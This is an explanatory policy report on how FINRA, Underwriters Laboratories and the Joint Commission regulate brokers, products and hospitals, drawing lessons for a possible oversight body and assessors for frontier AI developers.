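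FINRA has no subpoena power, but its rules require brokers to hand over records and testify, and it can bar anyone who refuses. In May 2026, the SEC upheld a broad reading of this power, ruling that FINRA can still compel testimony after sending a Wells notice, a letter warning someone of likely charges (Soto and Bustillo, 2026, *How Wells Notice Ruling Signals Future Of SEC Enforcement*). Most cases settle, but those that don't can last a very long time, as the case of the broker John Saad shows.

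In 2006 Saad claimed expenses for a business trip he never took. His employer discovered this and fired him. FINRA began an investigation, during which he gave misleading answers, and its enforcement staff filed a complaint in 2007. A hearing panel, normally made up of one FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry, barred him from the business.

Saad appealed to the National Adjudicatory Council, FINRA's internal appeals body, which upheld the bar in 2009. He then appealed to the SEC, which can cancel or reduce a FINRA penalty but can't increase it. The SEC upheld the bar in 2010. FINRA (2016) later proposed expanding the council to 15 members with a non-industry majority, and the SEC approved the proposal.

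The federal appeals court in Washington sent the case back in 2013 because the SEC had ignored facts in Saad's favor, including that his employer had already fired him. After further rulings by FINRA and the SEC, the court sent it back again in 2017, asking the SEC to consider whether a recent Supreme Court decision made the bar an unlawful punishment rather than a protection for investors. The court upheld the bar in 2020, 14 years after the false expense claim.

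The appeals forced the SEC to justify punishing a fairly small theft with the most severe penalty available. But the delay was tolerable for the public only because a bar, unlike a fine or suspension, normally takes effect while the SEC considers an appeal. Courts have become less comfortable with penalties that take effect before SEC review, and in 2024 the same appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through an expedited process before the SEC had reviewed the case. Corso (2026), in *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*, reported in October that another broker has gone further and asked the Supreme Court to hear a challenge to FINRA's power to impose fines through its own hearings.

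### Immunity from lawsuits

People whom FINRA harms by mistake usually can't recover damages. Federal courts give SROs absolute immunity from private damages suits over their regulatory work, much as they protect judges and prosecutors. In 2004 and 2005, a scoring error led the NASD, FINRA's predecessor, to tell about 1,900 people that they had failed the main qualifying exam for brokers when they had actually passed. Some said they had lost jobs as a result. In 2008, the federal appeals court in Washington held that the test takers couldn't sue for damages.

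The argument for immunity is that a regulator will become timid or go bankrupt if every firm it disciplines, or every customer it fails to protect, can sue it. Immunity does not cover commercial activity. In 2007 another appeals court allowed an investor to sue the NASD and its Nasdaq market over advertisements that promoted shares in WorldCom, a telecommunications company that collapsed in an accounting fraud.

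SEC review is meant to take the place of lawsuits, and it partly does for a broker like Saad, because the SEC can overturn a penalty. But it doesn't compensate a customer who lost money because FINRA overlooked a fraud. If Congress gave an AI overseer the same immunity from lawsuits, people harmed by a model it had wrongly approved could recover their losses only from the developer.

### The Nasdaq affair

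The NASD's worst conflict of interest came from owning a stock market. It ran Nasdaq, where dealers called market makers quoted one price to buy a share and a higher price to sell it. The difference, called the spread, was their profit and the investor's cost. At the time, stock prices moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents.

In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), the finance professors William Christie and Paul Schultz examined quotes for 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks in 1991. For 70 of them, including Apple, market makers almost never quoted odd eighths, such as $10⅛ or $10⅜. Comparable stocks on the New York and American exchanges were quoted in the full range of eighths. If every dealer sticks to even eighths, the spread can't fall below 25 cents. Christie and Schultz found no innocent explanation that fit the data and suggested that the dealers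 might be tacitly colluding.

Newspapers reported the finding in late May 1994. A follow-up study by Christie, Schultz and Jeffrey Harris found that dealers in Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and Amgen began to use odd eighths the next day, and that average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. The dealers' defenders answered that prices in many competitive markets cluster on round numbers, which may explain some of the original pattern but not why so many dealers changed their habits overnight.

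The Justice Department brought an antitrust case against 24 firms, which they settled in 1996 without admitting wrongdoing. Investors later won about $1 billion in settlements from a larger group of dealers. The SEC reported in August 1996 that the NASD had not properly investigated or enforced its rules and that market makers had gained undue influence over its regulatory work. The SEC censured the NASD, which agreed to spend another $100 million on enforcement over five years and accepted 14 undertakings, including strong public representation in its governance. By then the NASD had moved regulation into a separate subsidiary, and it sold its last stake in Nasdaq in 2006.

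FINRA now wants to undo one of these reforms. On 2 November it asked the SEC to approve a smaller board on which industry governors would outnumber public governors by one or two, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). Governors could serve up to nine consecutive years instead of six, and the audit committee would keep a public majority. FINRA argues that selling Nasdaq removed the conflict behind the 1996 order, and that more industry governors would bring expertise and represent a wider range of firms.

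The sale removed the particular conflict that corrupted the NASD, but a general one remains because brokers still have an interest in lenient rules. The SEC had not announced a decision by late November, and its choice will show how durable the safeguards on an AI body might be. If Congress leaves the requirement for a public majority to an agency order, an agency more sympathetic to the industry could later remove it.

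### Madoff and Stanford

Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm belonged to the NASD and then to FINRA for decades, and Madoff had been chairman of Nasdaq. He ran a Ponzi scheme from the same firm, paying earlier investors with money from later ones. When he confessed in December 2008, his customers' statements showed about $65 billion, almost none of which existed. Two months later, the SEC charged Allen Stanford with a fraud of about $7 billion. His American brokerage, also a FINRA member, had sold certificates of deposit from a bank he owned in Antigua.

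FINRA's board appointed a committee under Charles Bowsher, a former head of Congress's audit body, to find out what had gone wrong. The committee reported in 2009 that at least five sources had given FINRA or the NASD credible warnings about Stanford's certificates between 2003 and 2005. Staff hesitated partly because they weren't sure whether an offshore bank's certificates counted as securities. In Madoff's case, examiners had found several facts that the committee thought they should have pursued, though it acknowledged that it had the benefit of hindsight.

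FINRA's main defense was that it had authority over brokers, while Madoff had run his fraud as an investment adviser, and advisers answer to the SEC or the states. The defense has some merit, but Madoff did not register as an adviser until 2006, and his brokerage supposedly held the customers' securities. Asking an outside record-keeper whether those securities existed could have exposed him. FINRA later created an office to detect fraud. The committee also recommended that Congress consider extending FINRA's authority to advisers, but Congress hasn't extended it.

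The SEC did no better. Its inspector general found that it received six substantive complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008 but failed to uncover his scheme despite several examinations and investigations. He also found that staff in its Fort Worth office had suspected since 1997 that Stanford was running a Ponzi scheme. A purely governmental system might have missed the same frauds, but a supervised SRO is supposed to give the public two chances to catch a fraud, and here both failed. Each overseer could also treat the suspicious business as partly someone else's responsibility.

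### Repeat offenders

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) examines ordinary misconduct, about which scandals reveal little. It uses the records of about 1.2 million people who worked as registered advisers between 2005 and 2015, taken from BrokerCheck, a public database that FINRA runs. The paper counts six kinds of record as misconduct, including customer disputes that ended in a settlement or award, regulatory penalties, and dismissals after allegations of wrongdoing.

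They found that 7 percent of advisers had such a record, and at some of the largest firms the share exceeded 15 percent. About a third of these advisers were repeat offenders. An adviser with a record was five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 percent of those who did found another job in the industry within a year, often at a firm whose advisers had worse records than usual. Misconduct was more common in counties with many elderly residents and low levels of education.

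These results suggest that some firms specialize in customers who don't check an adviser's history, so publishing the records isn't enough to protect them. Critics often say FINRA should bar more offenders. FINRA's *Key Statistics* show that it barred 1,102 people from 2020 to 2024, a small number in an industry with more than 600,000 registered representatives.

The study has limits as evidence against FINRA. A firm may settle a weak complaint because fighting it would cost more, so a settlement does not prove wrongdoing. The study also didn't compare FINRA with another regulator, so it does not show whether SEC inspectors would have kept more offenders out. In FINRA's defense, the study was possible only because FINRA makes brokers' records public. FINRA's economists had earlier found that the riskiest fifth of brokers accounted for more than half of the harm to investors. In 2021 the SEC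 approved a FINRA rule that can require firms with unusually bad records to set money aside, which gives them a financial reason not to hire repeat offenders.

### What an AI body could copy

Compulsory membership is the easiest part of FINRA to copy, and probably the most important. The day-trading rule and the Nasdaq reforms mattered because no dealer could escape them by leaving the NASD or FINRA. Agency review of rules could also work for AI, if the supervising agency knew AI as well as the SEC knows securities markets.

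An appeals process like Saad's would need more adaptation for AI. A barred broker can do little further harm while he appeals, but a developer might already have released the disputed model. An AI body would need the power to restrict a model during an appeal, and the agency would need a short deadline to confirm or lift the restriction.

FINRA also depends on having thousands of members. It can expel a firm without much effect on the market, and it expelled 19 from 2020 to 2024. A government that relies on a leading AI laboratory for its own work might be reluctant to let anyone expel that laboratory. FINRA can also usually find industry panelists who don't compete directly with the accused. In an AI organization with a dozen members or fewer, nearly every qualified panelist would work for a rival, a partner or the accused company.

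The last difference is how settled the law is. Andrew Tuch, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, told Le360 (2026) that everything governing FINRA had either passed Congress or come about under SEC supervision. FINRA charged Saad under a rule that requires brokers to observe "just and equitable principles of trade". The phrase is vague, but brokers have a fair idea of what it forbids from decades of decisions by FINRA, the SEC and the courts. A rule requiring AI developers to take reasonable precautions against catastrophe would start with no such history, and its first cases might concern the most dangerous models anyone had built.

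## How does Underwriters Laboratories certify products?

FINRA can expel a firm from its industry, but Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the best-known American product certifier, can only refuse or withdraw its mark. For decades that was enough to keep many electrical products off the market. Insurers, local codes and shops gave the mark this power long before a federal agency supervised UL.

### How a private mark gained public force

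William Henry Merrill, an electrical inspector, founded UL in Chicago in 1894 with money from fire insurers. Electric lighting was new, and insurers were paying large claims for fires caused by faulty wiring. An insurer could charge more for a building with untested equipment, or refuse to cover it, so manufacturers had a reason to submit their products for testing. The insurers wanted strict tests because they paid for fire damage. UL later came to depend on manufacturers' fees, which weakened this safeguard against lax testing.

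Local governments gave the tests legal weight. Many adopted the National Electrical Code, a privately written set of wiring rules first published in 1897, and their inspectors usually accepted a laboratory's listing as evidence that equipment was safe. Large retailers also preferred certified goods. In a Massachusetts case about a hand-pumped fire extinguisher, Judge Wilkins observed that such a product needed approval from a recognized independent tester to sell successfully.

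Federal workplace law came last, after Congress created OSHA in 1970. The agency's early rules required employers to use approved equipment. According to OSHA's final rule in the Federal Register (1988), 23 provisions named UL and Factory Mutual, a testing body owned by industrial insurers, and OSHA read 13 of them as allowing no other laboratory. For example, only those two could approve a fire extinguisher for a truck carrying explosives. A private laboratory's decision could therefore determine whether an employer was breaking federal law.

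### Certifying an electric heater

For a manufacturer that wants to sell a portable electric heater, the standard is UL 1278, which covers movable room heaters and those that hang on a wall or ceiling. Heating systems built into a floor or ceiling are covered by UL 2683. PolicyRisk's *UL Wants to Test Even More Stuff for OSHA* reports that OSHA proposed adding UL 2683 to its list of acceptable standards in May 2026.

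A heater manufacturer sends samples to the laboratory with details of their parts and materials. Engineers check the wiring, insulation and casing, then run the heater and measure how hot it gets. They also misuse it on purpose, for instance by tipping it over or covering its air outlets with cloth, to see whether it could start a fire. If a sample fails, the manufacturer has to change the design and try again.

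If the samples pass, UL lists the heater and writes a detailed description of it. The manufacturer may put the mark only on heaters that match the description, so it can't quietly switch to a cheaper thermostat.

UL's inspectors then visit the factory without warning, typically about four times a year. They compare heaters from the production line with the description, check that the manufacturer is running the required electrical tests, and sometimes send samples back to the laboratory. These visits make up for a weakness in the first round of testing, where the manufacturer chose the samples.

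OSHA lets each laboratory decide how much factory inspection a product needs. The laboratory must also make checks in the field. In 1988 OSHA gave three purposes for these field checks: catching misuse of the mark, checking whether products that draw complaints meet the standard, and sometimes learning whether the standard itself works.

When an inspector finds a mismatch, the manufacturer has to fix the heaters or remove the mark. In serious cases UL can withdraw the listing and warn the public, but it can't order a recall. OSHA had proposed that laboratories provide for recalls of hazardous products, but dropped the idea in 1988 because it had caused considerable confusion. Dealing with dangerous heaters already in people's homes is up to the manufacturer and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency that oversees recalls.

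### How OSHA supervises the laboratories

OSHA's current rule, *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory* in the eCFR, sets four conditions. A laboratory must be independent, have the staff and equipment to do the tests, follow up on certified products, and have fair procedures for reporting results and handling complaints.

Recognition covers only the products and standards that OSHA names, so a laboratory could in principle certify only safety cans. To widen its scope, a laboratory must apply again, and the public gets at least 15 days to comment. OSHA (2026) took comments until 8 June on such an application from Intertek, a UL competitor. OSHA also removes standards from its list, including 16 in 2026, according to Lab Manager.

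When no existing standard fits a product, the rule lets a laboratory propose its own test, and OSHA judges whether that test provides an adequate level of safety. OSHA called this "experimental" testing in 1988 and warned that a laboratory qualified for routine work might not be capable of it. Almost all testing of frontier AI would currently fall into this category.

Laboratories pay OSHA in advance for the full cost of processing their applications and auditing their sites. This arrangement is safer than the one between laboratories and manufacturers, because a laboratory can't switch to a more lenient regulator. Laboratories still have a conflict of interest because manufacturers pay them for certification, but OSHA examines their ownership and other ties to manufacturers. According to OSHA's *Curtis-Straus LLC*, the agency first moved to deny renewal to the laboratory Curtis-Straus over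 concerns about its independence, then renewed its recognition in 2014.

OSHA must give a laboratory a chance to correct deficiencies before proposing to revoke its recognition. After the proposal, the laboratory has 60 days to fix them or request a hearing, where OSHA has the burden of proof. A laboratory applying for recognition has that burden itself, so OSHA can reject a weak laboratory more easily than it can remove one. In January 2008, OSHA revoked the recognition of Applied Research Laboratories, which had not adequately corrected deficiencies in its testing and did not request a hearing, according to ISHN's *OSHA revokes ARL's status as a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory* (2008).

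The program's best-documented weakness is delay. The Government Accountability Office's *Product Safety Laboratories* (2012) examined 13 recently approved applications and found that OSHA had taken between one and five years to decide them. Another 29 applications were pending, 12 of them for more than five years, which is how long a recognition lasts. GAO attributed the delays to the breadth of the staff's duties and unclear application procedures, and the Labor Department agreed to review the process. A five-year wait for a new laboratory is tolerable for heater technology but would not be for AI, because the models an assessor had applied to test would be out of use by the time it was approved.

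### The laboratory that sued OSHA

OSHA opened the market to other laboratories only after one of them sued the agency. Compliance Engineering's *Lenny and Goliath* (1995), a trade-magazine account sympathetic to the challenger, describes a 25-year campaign by Leonard Frier, who ran MET, a small Baltimore laboratory. OSHA's main electrical rule accepted laboratories "such as" UL, but the agency gave MET no way to show that it qualified. OSHA adopted an application procedure in 1973 and never used it. The Federal Trade Commission complained twice that competitors were shut out.

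MET sued in 1982, and the next year OSHA agreed to delete the two laboratories' names and create a workable procedure. OSHA conceded in 1984 that its rules had created a "duopoly", but it missed its deadline for replacing them. MET sued again in 1987, and an exasperated judge gave OSHA 120 days, which led to the 1988 rule. UL's representative had told OSHA's hearing, "We don't want to be singled out, named. Take it out."

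But OSHA then recognized UL and Factory Mutual for five years without making them meet the new requirements, and extended the arrangement when it ran out. MET had to seek approval before using each new standard, while UL could use new standards immediately. UL also let some manufacturers do much of the testing themselves. OSHA's lead auditor warned his superiors that these programs appeared to go beyond what the agency permitted.

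In February 1995, a court ruling on MET's third suit ordered OSHA to finish reviewing the two laboratories. A month later, OSHA issued an interpretation of its rules that accommodated UL's practices. A laboratory could accept a manufacturer's test data under certain conditions, as long as the laboratory kept the final decision, but manufacturers still couldn't certify their own products. OSHA formally recognized UL that June.

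The compromise was defensible, since nobody had shown that UL's programs endangered anyone. But the magazine put UL's share of the market for listing electrical appliances and equipment at 80 percent or more, so OSHA could hardly have shut UL down. The government might become just as dependent on the first competent AI assessor, and could be similarly tempted to fit the rules to the assessor's habits. It would also have to decide how to treat developers' test data, because AI developers already run many of their own safety tests.

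### UL's three organizations and the stock market

UL had another advantage that the lawsuits didn't affect. OSHA found in 1988 that most of the standards its laboratories used came from UL, so UL's rivals were testing products against UL's own standards. UL has since divided its work among three organizations. Two are nonprofits, UL Research Institutes, which studies hazards, and UL Standards & Engagement, which writes standards. The third, UL Solutions, is a company that charges to test and certify products.

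Ownership still links the two organizations. In its prospectus, UL Solutions (2024) identified the nonprofit UL Standards & Engagement as its only shareholder before the company went public that April. The nonprofit sold all the shares on offer, so the company raised no money. UL Standards & Engagement received $1.03 billion for 19.4 percent of its holding and planned to spend the money on standards, advocacy and its research affiliate. That September, with the share price up 93 percent, the nonprofit offered another 20 million shares for sale, according to Bloomberg's *UL Backer to Sell 20 Million Shares After Stock Nearly Doubles* (2024).

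The nonprofit keeps control through shares that carry ten votes each. IFR's *UL Solutions prices upsized NYSE IPO at US$28* reported that this arrangement ends after seven years, or earlier if the nonprofit's stake falls below 35 percent.

Outside shareholders want growth, and an easy way for a certifier to grow is to make approval quicker and easier than its competitors do. UL Solutions also has a strong reason to stay strict, because its mark is worth little if people stop trusting it. But lenient testing brings in business at once, while the damage to a certifier's reputation may take years to appear. A nonprofit owner can more easily wait for returns, so the end of its voting control may matter more than the listing did. The listing is not evidence that UL's testing has become weaker.

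The nonprofit also has a conflict of interest. It writes standards and profits when UL Solutions sells more tests, so it has a financial interest in requiring more testing. A legislature that wanted to separate standard-writing from testing for AI would also have to ensure that the standards writer doesn't profit from the tests.

### Hoverboards

A certifier can test only for hazards that someone has thought to write a test for. Hoverboards (two-wheeled, self-balancing scooters) became popular in 2015, before any standard covered them as a whole. Their lithium-ion batteries could overheat and catch fire. According to In Compliance Magazine's *CPSC Issues Notice on Hoverboards*, from 1 December 2015 to 17 February 2016 the CPSC received 52 reports of hoverboard fires, which together destroyed two homes and caused more than $2 million in damage.

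UL published UL 2272, a standard for hoverboards, early in 2016. It had certified batteries and chargers for years, but under the new standard it tested them together with the rest of the electrical drive train, as Consumerist's *Hoverboards That Don’t Comply With UL Safety Standards Now Considered Defective, Hazardous* (2016) reported. CPSC's *Hoverboard Safety Alert* warned buyers that a hoverboard with a compliant battery pack could still fail the standard. Similarly, an AI model that passes tests on its own may become dangerous once a company connects it to other software.

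UL 2272 was nominally voluntary, but on 18 February 2016 Howell (2016), the CPSC's acting head of compliance, urged manufacturers, importers and retailers to follow it, and the agency announced that it considered hoverboards that didn't meet the standard defective. No hoverboard on the market met it at the time, according to ABC7 Chicago's *CPSC* (2016). In July, ten firms recalled about 501,000 hoverboards, according to CPSC's *Self-Balancing Scooters/Hoverboards Recalled by 10 Firms Due to Fire Hazard* (2016). In a letter that replaced Howell's, Kaye (2018) cited a later fire that local officials blamed on a charging hoverboard that did not comply with the standard.

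This response was fast for safety regulation because engineers already understood how lithium batteries fail, and because the fires were frequent and easy to trace. An AI hazard might be poorly understood, and its accidents might be rare or hard to trace. A first accident on the scale that the FRONTIER Act addresses would do far too much harm to be an acceptable way to learn what to test.

### Can victims sue the certifier?

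Certifiers don't have the absolute immunity that protects FINRA. American courts often apply a rule that a person who undertakes a safety service for someone else can be liable to third parties hurt by careless work, for example if the third parties or the client relied on it. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corporation* (Steel, 1967), a plaintiff sued UL for negligence over a fire extinguisher that had exploded, and the federal judge refused UL's request for judgment without a trial.

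A certifier's liability depends heavily on what it undertook to do. In 2003 a California appeals court rejected a claim against UL over a man exposed to asbestos while repairing small appliances. UL had tested such appliances for dangers like fire and electric shock, and had never undertaken to protect repairmen from cancer. But in 1994 another California court allowed a negligence claim against a plumbing association whose mark was on defective pipe. Wholesalers wouldn't sell pipe that lacked the mark, and building inspectors wouldn't accept such pipe.

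Bodies that only write standards have had mixed results in liability suits. Heidt (2010) cites two New Jersey cases. In one, the court excused a swimming pool trade association from liability to an injured diver. In the other, the court held that an association of blood banks owed a duty of care to a patient who had caught HIV from a transfusion.

Buyers may read more into a UL mark than it means. In *Badalamenti v. Resideo Technologies*, a federal court dismissed claims that the words "UL Listed" were false. The product was on UL's list, so the statement was true even if the product didn't meet the standard, as the plaintiff alleged.

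An AI law could leave the same gap. If an assessor agrees to test only whether a model can help with biological weapons, the victims of a cyberattack that the model aided may have no claim against the assessor, even if its work was careless. The law should therefore state which hazards an assessor must examine and who may rely on the result.

### The Cyber Trust Mark

UL's most recent attempt to take on a public role ended badly. In December 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) chose UL Solutions as lead administrator of the US Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary label the FCC had created for internet-connected consumer products that meet cybersecurity requirements. The company became responsible for developing the program's standards and testing procedures.

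In June 2025 the FCC paused the Cyber Trust Mark program because UL Solutions was part of a joint venture with a Chinese firm and had testing sites in China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026). Nextgov's *UL Solutions withdraws as lead admin for FCC cyber label program* (2026) reported that the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, told an internal national security group to investigate UL and other administrators. UL withdrew on 19 December. In its letter, quoted in MeriTalk's *UL Solutions Withdraws as Lead Administrator for FCC’s Cyber Trust Mark Program*, UL said only that it had delivered many of the role's "foundational elements" and referred to "other considerations". The FCC noted that another administrator had already left in August.

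A product certifier needs sites near the factories it inspects, and many of those factories are in China. UL's commercial network qualified it for the job but also made it politically vulnerable. An AI assessor would see model weights and unpublished test results, so officials would probably examine its foreign clients and owners even more closely. Congress would be wise to decide which foreign ties to allow before choosing an assessor, and to have more than one candidate ready.

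### From heaters to AI models

AI assessors could most usefully copy UL's follow-up inspections. A developer might pass its tests with strong safeguards, then loosen those safeguards because customers complained. An assessor allowed to make unannounced checks at any time could compare the model in use with the one it had approved. It could do some of this checking by posing as an ordinary customer, which costs less than visiting a factory.

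Separating standard-writing from testing would also work for frontier AI, provided the standard-writer and the testers had different owners. This would change the FRONTIER Act considerably, because the bill has each assessor propose its own benchmarks. A common standard would stop assessors from competing for clients by offering easier tests, though they could still be lax in applying it.

Insurers would have less influence over AI safety than they had over electrical safety in 1894. Fires were common and each one destroyed a limited amount of property, so insurers could calculate what faulty wiring cost them. They may be able to do the same for everyday AI losses such as leaked data or bad advice, but not for a catastrophe that has never happened and might bankrupt them. Thomas's doubts about lawsuits also apply to insurance, since a developer that could never pay for a catastrophe has little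 reason to insure against one.

The biggest difference from frontier AI is the product. A heater doesn't change from one day to the next, and its main dangers are fire, burns and electric shock. UL can list those dangers, test for each and describe the approved design precisely enough for an inspector to notice a different thermostat. Nobody has a complete list of what a frontier model might do, and its developer can change it overnight. Even an honest assessor with a good standard could certify only that a particular version had passed the tests devised so far.

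## Does Joint Commission accreditation make hospitals safer?

The Joint Commission, a private nonprofit, has inspected American hospitals since the early 1950s. Its visits seem to make hospitals slightly safer while inspectors are there, but patients in accredited hospitals do only about as well as patients in hospitals that government inspectors check. A hospital is harder to certify than a heater because its safety depends on what hundreds or thousands of people do each day. An inspector has to judge the organization as well as its equipment, and an assessor of an AI developer would have to do the same.

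### Deemed status

Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays only hospitals that meet its health and safety conditions. Few American hospitals could stay open without that money. A hospital can have state inspectors check it on behalf of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, or it can pay a private accreditor to inspect it. If it passes the accreditor's inspection, it gets "deemed status", which means CMS treats it as meeting Medicare's conditions without a routine government inspection.

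Congress created this option in the Medicare law of 1965. The new program had to approve thousands of hospitals quickly, and the Joint Commission, which associations of doctors and hospitals had founded in 1951, was already inspecting many of them. The law singled out the Joint Commission by name. According to MDedge's *Joint Commission Now Under CMS Oversight*, its authority was automatic and CMS did not oversee it. UL once had a similar privilege in OSHA's rules, but a competitor could sue OSHA over a rule, whereas only Congress could change the Medicare statute.

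GAO's *CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals* (2004) suggested that Congress give CMS the same authority over the Joint Commission as it had over other accreditors. It reported that state inspectors had re-examined 500 accredited hospitals in fiscal years 2000 to 2002 and found serious deficiencies in 157. The Joint Commission had not identified serious deficiencies in 123 of those 157 hospitals.

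Congress did so on 15 July 2008, as part of a Medicare law passed over President Bush's veto. The Joint Commission accredited 88 percent of U.S. hospitals at the time, according to AORN's *Joint Commission Must Reapply for Hospital Deeming Authority*. Ending its authority abruptly would have left state inspectors with thousands of extra hospitals to inspect, so the law allowed a 24-month transition. The Joint Commission had to win approval from CMS (2009) before its old status expired in July 2010.

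CMS's *Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs) and Preventing AO Conflicts of Interest* (2026), the agency's latest rule on accreditors, describes how CMS approves them. CMS compares an accreditor's standards with Medicare's and reviews its inspection methods, staff training, enforcement and finances. The public has 30 days to comment. CMS must decide within 210 days, which should prevent the five-year waits that GAO found at OSHA, although the 210 days begin only when the application is complete. Approval lasts up to six years, after which the accreditor must reapply. In a June memo to state inspectors, CMS (2026) counted nine approved accreditors for hospitals and other health facilities.

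### From arrival to decision

Accreditors usually carry out a full inspection, called a survey, every 32 to 36 months. CMS requires them to arrive unannounced, so that a hospital can't call in extra staff, clear its corridors or tidy its records. But hospitals could often guess when a survey was coming. Some told CMS that their accreditor came in the same week or month of every cycle, or that its request for payment revealed an upcoming survey. Some accreditors let hospitals pick "blackout" days when no survey would happen, and some gave up to an hour's notice.

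One commenter defended the Joint Commission's advance notice, which included photographs and biographies of the surveyors, as protection against impostors. CMS answered that state inspectors show their credentials at the door, and that the hospitals they inspect had not reported any impostors.

The Joint Commission's surveyors trace the care of individual patients. A surveyor might choose a patient who came in with a broken hip, read the record, and then follow the patient's route from the emergency department through surgery to the ward. The surveyor asks staff how they identified the patient and watches them prepare medicines. If several traces reveal the same lapse, the team looks for a fault in the hospital's systems. The method is supposed to show what staff do, which may differ from the procedures in the hospital's manuals.

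The surveyors rate each problem by how likely it is to cause harm and how widespread it is. Medicare has its own scale. A standard-level deficiency is a limited breach, while a condition-level deficiency substantially limits a hospital's ability to give adequate care, or endangers patients. The worst category, immediate jeopardy, covers breaches that have caused or are likely to cause serious injury or death.

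The hospital normally has 60 days to show the Joint Commission that it has corrected its problems, and surveyors return if the findings were serious. If the hospital doesn't correct them, or if surveyors find an immediate threat to life, the Joint Commission can move to deny accreditation, and the hospital can contest the decision. Losing accreditation doesn't automatically end Medicare payments. State inspectors take over oversight of the hospital, and CMS decides whether it can stay in Medicare.

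CMS reviewed 22 applications from accreditors between 2017 and September 2021, watched some of their surveyors at work, and found lapses in some surveys. In nine cases the accreditor had reviewed too few records. In three, surveyors hadn't watched staff carry out care such as giving medicines or treating wounds. One team noticed that nurses weren't documenting who had handled narcotics, but never read the pharmacy's policies or interviewed its staff. CMS doesn't name the accreditors, so these lapses may not have been the Joint Commission's.

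### Inspecting the inspectors

CMS has also checked accreditors more directly through validation surveys, in which state inspectors re-examined a hospital soon after the accreditor's visit. *2020 Report to Congress* (Plunkett) gives 60 days as the intended limit. CMS then calculated a disparity rate for each accreditor, which was the share of validation surveys for that accreditor in which the state found at least one condition-level deficiency the accreditor had missed.

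The disparity rate is easy to misread because its denominator includes hospitals with no serious deficiencies, so an accreditor can have a low rate just because most of its hospitals are good. In GAO's sample of 500 hospitals, the Joint Commission missed serious deficiencies at 123, a disparity rate of about 25 percent. But only 157 of the 500 had any serious deficiencies, so the Joint Commission missed them at 78 percent of the hospitals that had them. GAO recommended that CMS change how it calculates the rate.

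The 2026 rule still relies on fiscal year 2019 figures, which cover all approved accreditors together. The 2018 column below is calculated from the changes CMS reports.

| Type of facility | Disparity rate, 2018 | Disparity rate, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 47% | 42% |
| Psychiatric hospitals | 38% | 45% |
| Critical access hospitals (small rural hospitals) | 41% | 46% |
| Outpatient surgery centers | 41% | 34% |
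| Hospices | 16% | 19% |
| Home health agencies | 19% | 8% |

The hospital figure means that at least 42 percent of the re-examined hospitals had a serious deficiency that an accreditor had recently failed to report. That is a bad result, even though a few of the problems may have arisen between the two visits and, as several commenters told CMS, state inspectors differ from one another. Many of the missed deficiencies also concerned buildings and fire safety, which can be serious without affecting most patients' care, but Plunkett lists infection control and patients' rights among the recurring failures too.

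CMS suspended these surveys during the pandemic and hadn't resumed them by June 2026, though it continued to publish annual reports. It now plans to have government inspectors accompany and observe the accreditor's team. In 2024 CMS had proposed measuring both the outcome of surveys and the way accreditors conduct them, but its memo on the final rule mentions only a "process disparity rate".

Joint visits, in which an official accompanies the surveyors, spare hospitals a second inspection and can reveal bad habits that a comparison of results would not explain. But surveyors will probably be more thorough while the official is there. An independent second inspection is therefore better evidence of what they usually miss, although observation can show that they know how to inspect a hospital.

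### Do patients do better?

Disparity rates measure agreement between inspectors. Two studies looked instead at what happened to patients.

*Association between Patient Outcomes and Accreditation in US Hospitals* (Lam et al., 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies inspected. The study used the records of about 4.2 million Medicare patients aged 65 or over who were admitted for one of 15 common medical conditions or six kinds of surgery, and adjusted for differences in how ill the patients were.

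Among medical patients, 10.2 percent of those admitted to accredited hospitals died within 30 days, compared with 10.6 percent of those admitted to state-inspected hospitals. The difference did not meet the threshold for statistical significance that the researchers had set in advance. Accredited hospitals had a significantly lower readmission rate for medical patients, 22.4 percent against 23.2 percent. The death rate after surgery was 2.4 percent in both groups, and patients rated the state-inspected hospitals slightly higher. The researchers found no significant difference in deaths or readmissions between hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission and those accredited by its rivals.

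If the gap in medical deaths were real, it would mean four fewer deaths per thousand patients, a worthwhile improvement. But hospitals choose their inspector, and the state-inspected ones tend to be smaller and more rural, so statistical adjustment may not make the two groups comparable. The study also couldn't test whether inspection works at all, because both groups had inspectors. It provides little evidence that private accreditors do either a better or a worse job than the government.

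*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) used a cleverer design, comparing 244,787 Medicare admissions during Joint Commission survey weeks with about 1.46 million in the three weeks before and the three weeks after, at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. Patients don't know when the surveyors will arrive, so those admitted during a survey week should resemble those admitted shortly before or after it.

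Thirty-day mortality was 7.03 percent for patients admitted during survey weeks and 7.21 percent for those admitted in other weeks. After adjustment, the difference was 0.12 percentage points, or roughly one fewer death per 830 admissions during survey weeks. The difference was larger in major teaching hospitals, at 0.38 points. Mortality rose again after the surveyors left.

The most likely explanation is that staff take more care when watched, but the researchers couldn't identify what staff did differently. Admissions and the measured rates of safety problems, such as certain infections, barely changed, and the confidence interval for the overall effect almost included zero. Still, the result weakens one argument hospitals made to CMS, that even a day's notice is too short to change a survey's outcome. It suggests that hospitals can improve as soon as surveyors arrive, in which case surveyors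 don't see a typical week even on a surprise visit.

### Selling advice to hospitals

Accreditors have a conflict of interest because the hospitals they survey pay them and can switch to another accreditor or to the state. Some accreditors also sell the same hospitals advice on how to pass. The Joint Commission's affiliate, Joint Commission Resources, does consulting. Consultants in the industry typically offer mock surveys, in which they rehearse the inspection and report what they find.

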